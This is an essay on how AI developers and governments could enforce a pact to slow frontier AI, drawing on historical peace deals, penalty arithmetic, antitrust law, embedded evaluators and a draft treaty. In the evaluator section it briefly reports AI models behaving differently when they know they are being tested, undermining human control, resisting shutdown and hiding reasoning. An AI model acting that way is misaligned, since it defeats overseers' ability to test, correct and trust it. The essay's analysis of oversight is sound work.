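- Dispersive rules divide power between regions. They made democracies less stable after a conflict and had no consistent effect elsewhere.
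- Constraining rules limit what any leader can do, for example through independent courts and civilian control of the army. They helped in both settings.

The data mostly cover rules on paper, and the examples of countries with strong constraints include Singapore, where one party has governed since before independence. Countries that can write such rules may also have calmer politics to begin with, although the result held when Graham and colleagues used statistical methods intended to account for this. For AI developers, the finding suggests that limits applied to all of them by an independent body would do more to preserve a pact than giving each developer a seat on a joint committee.

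### South Africa's home-made enforcers

South Africa's rivals had no foreign army to hold them to their agreements, so they set up their own enforcers while still negotiating. In September 1991 the white government, the African National Congress (ANC) and the Inkatha Freedom Party, the ANC's main black rival, signed a national peace agreement with codes of conduct for parties and police. It created local peace committees in which party officials, police officers, clergy and business leaders tried to prevent violence before marches and funerals.

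The committees could mediate but not punish. About 14,000 people died in political violence between 1990 and 1994, and nobody knows how many more would have died without the committees.

A commission led by the judge Richard Goldstone was better at finding violations. In November 1992 its investigators raided a military intelligence office and found evidence of a secret campaign to discredit the ANC. The following month President F. W. de Klerk suspended or retired 23 officers. The ANC also punished the government. It broke off talks after a massacre in the township of Boipatong in June 1992, and its trade union allies led a two-day general strike that August.

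From December 1993 until the election, South Africa's Transitional Executive Council, with members from most of the negotiating parties, supervised the government. It could block official decisions that would give one side an unfair advantage. In March 1994 the ruler of Bophuthatswana, a nominally independent black "homeland", refused to take part in the election. His own police and soldiers mutinied, South African troops moved in, and the government and the council removed him. The council's own peacekeeping force, which combined members of rival armies, did so badly on its first deployment that the regular army had to take over.

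The sunset clause protected the side that expected to lose the election. It kept white officials in their jobs for a time and gave every party with at least 5% of the seats a share of the cabinet for five years. De Klerk's National Party won about a fifth of the vote and joined the cabinet, but withdrew in 1996, three years early.

By then South Africa also had a court that could rule that the majority had broken the deal. Before the election, the negotiators had agreed on 34 principles that the final constitution must respect, and had assigned a new Constitutional Court to check that it did. In September 1996 the court refused to certify the first text, although the elected assembly had approved it by a huge majority. Among other faults, the text gave the provinces too little power and made the bill of rights too easy to amend. The assembly revised it, and the court approved the new version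 in December.

The court had no troops, and the ANC gave up little by obeying it because most of the text survived. Still, South Africa's new institutions did provide reassurance, although Walter had argued that new institutions staffed by former enemies could hardly reassure anyone. One likely reason is that neither side was defenceless while the institutions were new, since the government still commanded the army and the ANC could call strikes.

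The negotiators wrote the test and chose who would apply it before anybody had a final text to defend. AI developers could likewise agree on the limit and the judge before starting their next large training runs, so that none of them could choose a definition to suit its own results.

### What outsiders can see inside AI companies

Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety report or hired an auditor by a deadline. It is much harder to know whether the developer is training a larger model than it promised or using an untested model in its own research.

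Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished product doesn't solve this, because a model can do harm during development, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face. Much of the risk also depends on how well the company monitors a model, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

Developers now have three kinds of arrangement with outside evaluators, and they differ in how much they let outsiders see and tell.

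| | Auditors under the Accord | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the company grants | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Selected models, data and staff, depending on the assessor |
| Right to publish | Not required | Yes, with no company veto | Yes, within agreed limits |
| Redaction | Not specified | Anthropic can remove non-public information, and METR can say whether this affected its findings | OpenAI can ask for confidential information to come out, and at least two assessors can explain the effect |
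| Who can end the arrangement | The company | Anthropic | The pilots are short, and OpenAI decides whether to extend access |

Anthropic's arrangement gives outsiders the most access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR staff have company equipment and desks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

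Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can withhold much of the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the arrangement was announced, reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. It could also disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

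A committee of the British Parliament then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". According to the letter, METR found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI itself was likely responsible for most of the acceleration. A speed limit on AI development would need this kind of measurement.

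In a pact, the rivals from whom Anthropic is hiding the evidence would be the people who most needed it. An evaluator could partly solve this problem by telling rivals only whether each developer was within the limit, and showing the evidence to a judge or regulator sworn to secrecy. METR has already run a common exercise for several developers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participant gave access to its most capable internal models and approved which non-public facts could appear.

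OpenAI's programme is narrower. In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks to examine a handful of models and some of OpenAI's tests. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also gets the full report. However, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a secret breach of a pause would involve such a model.

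Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months on whether models try to undermine human control. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But if an employee tells Apollo Research something important, Apollo Research can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can say so.

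The other two assessors named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers understand what happens inside their models. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

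In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects to the whole model because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't send its government examiners home. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job and that its staff have social ties to AI companies that would disqualify an accountant.

These are good reasons not to treat embedded evaluators as regulators. They could still be useful to a pact, because a company's rivals would take their expulsion as a warning. For that to work, the pact would have to treat expulsion itself as a violation, and the evaluators' access would have to last as long as the limits they were checking.

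### How large the penalty has to be

A company that cares only about money will keep an agreement if the probability of detection times the penalty is greater than the gain from cheating. If a secret training run would earn a developer $2 billion and evaluators have a 25% chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed $8 billion to deter the developer.

The EU can fine developers of general-purpose AI up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a firm with $50 billion in revenue. This is the largest fine written specifically for these developers.

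| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a $2 billion gain | Share of $50 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 billion | 40% |
| 25% | $8 billion | 16% |
| 50% | $4 billion | 8% |
| 75% | $2.7 billion | 5.3% |
| 100% | $2 billion | 4% |

The maximum European penalty would not deter this firm even if detection were certain. With a 25% chance of detection, it would deter only violations that gain the firm less than $375 million.

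The calculation assumes that a company caught cheating always pays the full fine. If the regulator imposes the full fine in only half of those cases, the necessary amount doubles to $16 billion. The calculation also assumes that the company keeps what it gained by cheating. If the regulator could take that gain away, perhaps by making the company delete the model, a fine of $6 billion on top of that loss would be enough.

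Raising the chance of detection is usually better than raising the penalty. An evaluator with a 25% chance of spotting a secret project each quarter would have a 68% chance over a year if the inspections were independent, and the necessary penalty would fall to about $2.9 billion. Huge penalties may also deter honest companies from signing. If evaluators wrongly accused a compliant developer in one inspection out of 50, an $8 billion penalty would cost it an average of $160 million per inspection.

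Besides being fined, a developer that cheats might lose customers, employees and investors. But the gain from cheating may be far larger than the estimated $2 billion. A developer that expected a secret run to win the whole race would not care much about any fine it could afford.

### Laws that could supply the penalty

**The European Union** has a stronger sanction than fines, because the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. If the firm in the example earned a fifth of its revenue there and depended on that model, it could lose $10 billion a year, more than the $8 billion needed to deter it. But the law mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, so it might not apply to a secret model in a Californian data centre. Enforcement is also politically risky, since Trump has threatened tariffs in response to European fines on American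 technology companies.

A California law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also protects employees who report dangers, who may be the best placed to detect violations. A similar New York law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

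The penalties are small relative to a large developer's revenue. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which a firm with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Such fines may persuade a company to publish a document, because publishing costs little and anyone can see whether the company has done it, but they would not deter a profitable secret training run. A federal statute or the Trump administration's campaign against state AI regulation could also undo both laws.

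Congress could set much larger penalties and give evaluators a right of entry that no company could withdraw. So far it hasn't, and opponents blocked a bill from Senator Mark Warner.

**States can also sue**, as Florida has done. A judge can order a company to hand over internal documents, which no voluntary assessor can do. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, sometimes by years, so it would be a slow way to enforce a three-month pause.

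### Contracts and suppliers

Developers could agree by contract that any company that broke the limits would owe the others a fixed sum. American courts generally enforce such a clause only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and reject one designed to punish. A sum of $8 billion, set at four times the cheat's expected gain, would look like a punishment. Better detection would help here too, because with an 80% chance of detection the sum could fall to $2.5 billion, which the other companies might be able to defend as an estimate of their lost business.

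Developers would have to prove a breach without exposing their secrets, perhaps to a private arbitrator who relied on embedded evaluators. Antitrust law remains the main obstacle, because a court won't enforce a contract that illegally restrains competition.

Suppliers of cloud computing and chips could punish a violation much faster than a court could. A firm with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose about $8.3 billion in sales if its cloud provider cut it off for two months, though some of its costs would also stop. Withholding new chips would work more slowly, since the developer could keep using the chips it has. Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, so it would be much harder to punish in either way than a developer that rents its computing power.

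By Walter's standards, the suppliers have the power to punish but little interest in doing so. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so each would lose a customer's payments and some of the value of its stake if it cut that developer off. This would also hurt hospitals, schools and businesses that had broken no agreement. A supplier could limit that damage by stopping only large training runs, but it would have to distinguish them from the computing that serves the developer's customers. Suppliers that agreed to boycott a developer could face an antitrust suit unless a government had authorised the penalty in advance.

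## Who has to sign, and who is left out

A pact's penalties reach only companies that have signed it or that depend on a signatory. A useful signatory must be able to hurt the others if the talks fail, or they have little reason to offer it anything. It must also be able to make its own followers comply, or its promise is worth very little. Strong organisations tend to have both abilities, but a crowd can bring down a government without being able to guarantee that its members will go home afterwards.

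### Poland: who could deliver

Solidarity had about ten million members before the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981 and then banned the union. By 1988 it was much weaker, but strikes broke out that spring and again in August. Younger workers started many of them without waiting for the union's leaders. On 31 August the interior minister met Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity's leader, and offered talks. Wałęsa then persuaded the remaining strikers to go back to work, which tested his authority because some were reluctant.

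The government needed that authority. As part of the 1989 bargain, Solidarity promised not to strike and agreed to support a radical austerity programme, according to EBSCO. Przystanek Historia's *June elections the swan song of the Polish communism* explains that the rulers hoped to strengthen the system by bringing in part of the opposition and sharing responsibility for the country's problems. Solidarity mainly wanted to be legal again. According to New Eastern Europe's *The Polish Round Table*, its negotiators first saw the partly free election as a concession they had to make for legalisation, and only later as an opportunity.

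The authorities hoped an early election would leave Solidarity no time to prepare. But its supporters formed local committees across the country, printed posters and held meetings in halls that the Church provided. Solidarity won all 161 lower-house seats open to it and 99 of the 100 seats in the new Senate, as ENRS's *Polish legislative elections of 1989* records.

Solidarity then helped rescue the deal. Thirty-three prominent government candidates had stood unopposed but failed to win the required half of the vote, and the rules gave no way to fill their seats. Solidarity accepted a rule change that let the government side keep those seats. In July several Solidarity legislators deliberately spoiled their ballots or stayed away, and General Jaruzelski became president by a single vote. The opposition "did not reach for power", according to *The elections of 4 June 1989*, an account by IPN,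 Poland's state institute for recent history.

The Communists were the side that failed to hold its followers to the deal. The deal reserved 299 of the 460 seats for them and their allies, but the party itself held only 173. Country Studies' *The 1989 Elections* describes two of the allied parties as silent satellites until that August, when they switched sides. Their 103 seats gave Solidarity 264, enough to form a government. Polish History, a history website, concludes that the election invalidated most of the political agreements. That is true of their purpose, which was to keep the Communists in charge, but Solidarity had honoured the terms on seats and the presidency.

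An AI developer could repeat the Polish Communists' mistake by relying on a guarantee from a partner that has not signed. If a pact promised a lagging developer computing power from a cloud company outside the agreement, that company could withdraw as easily as Poland's small parties did.

### Egypt: leaders who could not bind each other

After President Hosni Mubarak fell in February 2011, the Egyptian army reached what Cammett calls tacit agreements with the Muslim Brotherhood, the country's largest Islamist movement. The agreements let officers keep their economic privileges, but because they were tacit, there was no list of limits to show when either side had crossed one.

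The Brotherhood was disciplined and could get its own members to comply with an agreement, but its leaders did not keep their promises to others. They had said they would not seek the presidency, but they nominated a candidate in March 2012. Before the final round that June, Mohamed Morsi promised secular politicians an inclusive government, and many of them later accused him of breaking his word. In November he exempted his own decrees from judicial review.

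His secular opponents had the reverse problem. Young activists, not party leaders, ran the petition campaign that brought enormous crowds onto the streets on 30 June 2013. If the party leaders had made a deal with Morsi that week, they probably couldn't have sent the crowds home. The army's leaders could command their soldiers but answered to no one themselves. The army removed Morsi on 3 July, even though his constitution had shielded its budget from ordinary parliamentary scrutiny.

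Morsi had no partner who could both accept a compromise and enforce it. Better organised parties still might not have saved Egypt's transition, which had other weaknesses, including the ideological polarisation that Cammett stresses.

### Spoilers, and the cost of leaving them out

A spoiler is a person or group, inside or outside an agreement, able and willing to wreck it. The political scientist Stephen Stedman, writing about civil wars in 1997, had a narrower meaning in mind, since his spoilers used violence. He distinguished three types by what they want:

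- A limited spoiler has specific demands, such as a share of power or physical safety, and may stop if it gets them.
- A greedy spoiler wants more when the risks are low and less when they are high, so concessions alone encourage it.
- A total spoiler wants complete power and will not settle for less.

Mistaking one type of spoiler for another is damaging. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge refused to disarm and boycotted the 1993 election. Stedman considered it a total spoiler, and the UN went ahead without it. Offering it a better deal would have wasted time, but going ahead without a limited spoiler can turn a manageable opponent into a permanent one.

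Some people already have the power to block AI policy. Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks persuaded the White House to call off an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models. OpenAI supported the order. Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies have both signed the Accord, which suggests that they object to particular rules rather than to all agreements, though it may only mean that the Accord requires very little.

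Adding signatories leaves fewer outsiders who could wreck a pact but makes agreement harder to reach. Suppose five developers are deciding whether their pact should take effect only if a sixth signs, and the sixth has a 70% chance of signing and would comply if it did. Requiring its signature makes sense only if it has more than a 30% chance of wrecking the pact from outside. If a pact required ten developers, each with an independent 70% chance of signing, all ten would sign only about 3% of the time. A pact should therefore require signatures only from the few companies that could ruin it and let the others join if they choose.

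Research on civil wars gives some support to deals that leave some parties out. Desirée Nilsson's 2008 article *Partial Peace* found that a government and the rebels who signed with it were no less likely to keep the peace with each other when other rebel groups stayed out. This may not carry over to AI, because a developer that keeps racing gains on every rival that has slowed down, whereas a rebel group that keeps fighting doesn't usually get stronger when others stop.

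### The developers outside the Accord

Microsoft and Amazon are the largest American developers that did not sign the Accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it. Zuckerberg had come up with the idea the week before, at a state dinner for China's president, and sent round a draft before the lunch. It is unclear why Microsoft and Amazon stayed out, though companies may be wary of signing a text that a competitor wrote.

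Microsoft doesn't appear to oppose safety rules. Two weeks earlier it had published its own draft code, which bars its models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* reports that Nadella backed deliberate pacing and wanted governance to extend beyond a few companies. Microsoft and Amazon matter to a pact more for the data centres they rent to other developers than for their own models.

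No Chinese or European developer signed either. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* quotes Amodei as saying at the White House meeting that the companies and Trump could "win safely", which doesn't sound like an invitation to Chinese rivals. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. The true gap is probably larger, because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

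If the American leaders halved their speed and Chinese developers kept theirs, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. A complete pause would end it in seven. The lead might last somewhat longer, since Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to learn from. But unless Chinese developers slowed down too, a pact among American companies could gain a year or so at most. Open weights make the problem worse, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

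### Whether chief executives can deliver their companies

A chief executive who signs an AI pact has to persuade investors, researchers and any future chief executive to support it, just as Lech Wałęsa had to persuade miners to go back to work.

**Investors.** Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can accept lower profits. Other leaders have less freedom. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. People who buy shares on that basis won't want growth to slow. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh the public interest against profit, but they don't have to choose a pause. Selling shares to the public could also make a company's promises slightly firmer, since investors can sue a listed company that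 misleads them about something important.

**Researchers** have more power than most employees because they are scarce and rival companies want to hire them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The same power could defeat a pause if researchers who wanted to keep working moved to a company that hadn't signed.

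Public dissent by AI researchers could help bring about a pact. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, agreed with Coxon and put his own estimate of the risk above 10% within ten years. Warnings like these inform the public, and Amodei's call for a slower pace came only days later. But Amodei may already have been planning it, and a researcher who resigns can no longer object from inside. Anthropic can also replace one researcher much more easily than a Polish mine could replace its whole workforce.

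A union of AI researchers across several companies would have a far more credible threat. It might also have a legal advantage, because American law largely exempts unions from antitrust rules. It is uncertain whether this exemption would cover a strike over the general dangers of AI rather than over pay or working conditions.

A new chief executive can quickly rewrite a safety policy. A contract between competitors, if legal, still binds a company after its leadership changes, and removing a limit from the company's charter usually requires a shareholder vote.

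### When slowing down together is illegal

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some, such as price-fixing and deals between competitors to restrict output, without asking whether they had good effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. An agreement to delay better models could fall into the first group, and even under the rule of reason, courts might not count safety as a benefit.

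The main precedent is a 1978 case against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one antitrust expert says the ruling arguably stops courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

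EU law is more explicit, naming limits on technical development among the agreements it prohibits. An agreement is exempt if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts no more than it has to, and leaves real competition in place. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, even though they had not fixed prices. That agreement made products dirtier, so AI companies could try to distinguish their own by arguing that it makes products safer, but they would have to prove it.

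The legal risk depends mostly on what the companies agree to do, roughly as follows.

| What the companies do | Risk under competition law |
|---|---|
| Each slows down by its own decision | Low |
| They jointly ask a government to limit everyone | Low |
| They share information about accidents and security flaws | Low to moderate, if they leave out prices and release plans |
| They write a common safety test | Moderate, and higher if newcomers can't meet it |
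| They agree to delay models or cap computing power | High |
| They agree to cut off a company that refuses | High |

The subscribers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September make a similar distinction. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, the Associated Press reports. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. To win, they will have to show that the chief executives' public replies to Amodei amounted to an agreement rather than just similar opinions. Their complaint also cites the July statement by employees of several labs as a sign that coordination had begun months earlier. Employees who campaign together for a slowdown may therefore add to their employers' legal trouble.

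### Exemptions, and safety as a cover

In his September essay, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". That waiver would let the companies compare risks but not agree on a limit. The request seems to have grown since. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

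Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because together these would protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse but also propose a way to structure safety talks.

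The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown can preserve the leading companies' advantage. As one respondent told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. But a company can benefit from a rule and still be right about the danger, so the terms of a pact are a better guide to its merits than the signatories' motives. A pact made in good faith would put the tightest limits on the largest developers, exempt companies too small to be dangerous, have someone other than the signatories set the limits, and expire unless a public authority renewed it.

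Almost all the Chamber's experts opposed a special exemption from Congress, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a plan. A letter would be quick and easy to withdraw, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers, or the European Commission from challenging the plan.

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. One strong tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Companies that follow these agreements gain a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. Officials have to supervise the meetings, and the attorney general has to find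 that an agreement less harmful to competition would not achieve the same purpose. These requirements would meet many of the objections to secret deals, but using the Act requires a president who wants the slowdown, and Trump has called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy".

### People who bear the risk without a seat

If AI development goes badly wrong, the harm will reach people beyond the signatories' customers. People in countries with no frontier developer face much of the same danger, but they can't vote out the American officials who oversee these companies. The public has no seat in the Accord either. Its leverage comes from elections, lawsuits and purchases, which are all slow.

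Pacts that exclude people can last, as Colombia's did, but those excluded may have to live with the privileges the signatories gave each other. Cammett argues in favour of such pacts that members of the old elite may become spoilers if a transition sweeps them away, so including them makes the change smoother even though the resulting democracy is less inclusive. For AI, this is a reason to include powerful companies in the talks, but not to exclude everyone else.

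Some evidence suggests that wider participation helps agreements last. In a 2012 study of peace agreements since the Cold War, Nilsson found that the risk of peace failing was 64% lower when civil society groups, such as churches and unions, took part in the settlement. Peace may be easier to make in countries with active civil societies, so participation probably explains only part of the difference. Timing also seems to matter. Todd Eisenstadt, Carl LeVan and Tofigh Maboudi studied 138 constitutions written between 1974 and 2011 and found that public involvement did more for democracy at the start of the process than in a vote on the finished text.

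Small, private talks have advantages. A leader can explore a concession without followers calling it a betrayal, and AI developers can discuss security weaknesses that they couldn't reveal to a thousand people. They are also faster. Drafting the EU code of practice involved nearly a thousand people and took more than nine months, while the Accord went from an idea at a dinner to a signed page by the following week. The code is much more detailed and demanding, though.

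In Poland, hundreds of people worked in the Round Table's groups on subjects from trade unions to the economy, while a few leaders settled the hardest disputes in private at a villa in Magdalenka, outside Warsaw. The arrangement worked, but some Poles still believe that the leaders made a corrupt secret bargain at Magdalenka. AI developers could discuss security flaws and the details of verification in private, with a government official present. But before anyone signs, they should publish the proposed limits, the reasons for them and the names of the people who will judge compliance, and give smaller developers, other governments and the public time to object.

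## Agreements between governments, with no authority above them

A pact among American developers alone would gain a year or so before Chinese developers caught up, and only China's government can make those developers slow down. Gaining more time would require an agreement between governments. A developer that breaks the EU's AI Act may face a fine, but no court or army can force the United States or China to comply with an agreement. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted illegally by supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The United States then used its veto, which China also has, to block a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

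Outside armies guaranteed some civil-war settlements, but no outsider could do that for two superpowers. Each would have to enforce an AI agreement against the other by resuming its own development, raising tariffs or withholding goods the other needs.

Governments also have to make promises about what other people will do. A company's chief executive can order a training run stopped, but an American president may need a new law to stop one. China's leaders depend on provincial officials, who may want their local AI company to win. So an agreement can fail even when both leaders intend to keep it.

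### Bargaining abroad and at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam described this problem in 1988 as a two-level game. Leaders negotiate with each other and also with the legislators, officials and companies at home whose support the deal needs. Putnam called the set of deals these domestic groups would accept the country's "win-set". Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

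In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to ban nuclear tests. Instruments could not reliably distinguish small underground tests from earthquakes, so the Americans insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union. By early 1963 they had reduced their demand to seven a year and doubted that the Senate would accept fewer. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three and complained that he had struggled to persuade his own ministers to go that far. The treaty they signed that August left out underground tests and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

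A difficult legislature can also help a negotiator. Suppose the United States wants to inspect many Chinese data centres each year and China wants it to inspect few. The president would settle for 20 and China's leaders would accept up to 60, so splitting the difference gives 40. If everyone knows that the Senate will reject anything below 40, the possible range shrinks to 40–60 and the midpoint rises to 50. But if China's security services also refuse to allow more than 35, there is no deal, although both leaders would have liked one.

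Putnam distinguished governments that break a deal by choice from those that can't get it approved or obeyed at home. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block it. Presidents can avoid that vote by making a less formal agreement, but their successors can leave it just as easily. Barack Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty, and Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

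An international deal can also strengthen people at home who already wanted the policies it requires. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Putnam found that each policy had supporters within the government that adopted it, but they had been losing the argument until foreign pressure helped them win.

Opposition to data centres might play a similar role for AI. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, cites a poll in which roughly two-thirds of Americans opposed building them. Local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Many opponents are worried about their electricity bills and may not care about superintelligence, but a president who wanted limits on computing could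 appeal to them for support. So far no president has tried, and García Herrero concludes that neither Washington nor Beijing intends to slow down.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft one of the most detailed AI treaties so far. MIRI is a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. The researchers argue that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe. They estimate that even if the United States and China both stopped, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

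Their treaty is therefore meant to cover the whole world, with the United States and China leading it. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. Keeping the council small would make the rules easier to change.

The main limit applies to the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal.
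- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs the coalition's approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10^22, anyone can train a model without permission.

These limits are very strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the maximum, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

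To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. They would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices in the chips might later replace some inspections.

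The treaty would also ban some research. Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power, so a limit on computing power alone would gradually stop working. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and make sure permitted training runs used only approved methods.

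Countries that didn't join would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Members could get security guarantees and a share of the permitted AI infrastructure. If a country was caught working towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then disrupt the project using "other means at their disposal", which leaves room for sabotage or military force.

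These penalties would work much better against a small country than against a founding member. Nobody could safely bomb a Chinese or American data centre. If either superpower cheated, the other could still impose sanctions and threaten to resume its own development, as in the model of two developers. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

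### What the treaty would cost

Scher and colleagues list the main drawbacks of their plan. The world would give up useful AI capabilities, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections might reveal sensitive information, and the treaty would hurt the AI industry and financial markets. Governments could misuse their new powers to track researchers and monitor computing. Scher and colleagues think the AI race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it might leave ten or fewer people in control of superintelligence.

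Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty's costs. A government that put the chance at one in a thousand might well disagree, and so might one that accepted the 10% but doubted that the treaty would hold. The restrictions would last until researchers had a record, over several years, of solving the relevant safety problems, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't think anyone can be confident it would be enough.

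The treaty would also let countries keep their chips, so a country that left could quickly start a large training run. If it had neither chips nor the factories that make them, it might need a decade or more to rebuild. But existing chips would also let the other side retaliate quickly, and if the members destroyed their chips, any hidden stock would be far more valuable.

### Regulators in a one-party state

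Many proposals assume that each country will have a regulator free from political pressure. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would protect national regulators from political interference and give them the power to stop training runs, withdraw licences and dissolve companies. Such independence fits China's system poorly, because regulators there answer to Communist Party leaders, who may also want the company under investigation to succeed.

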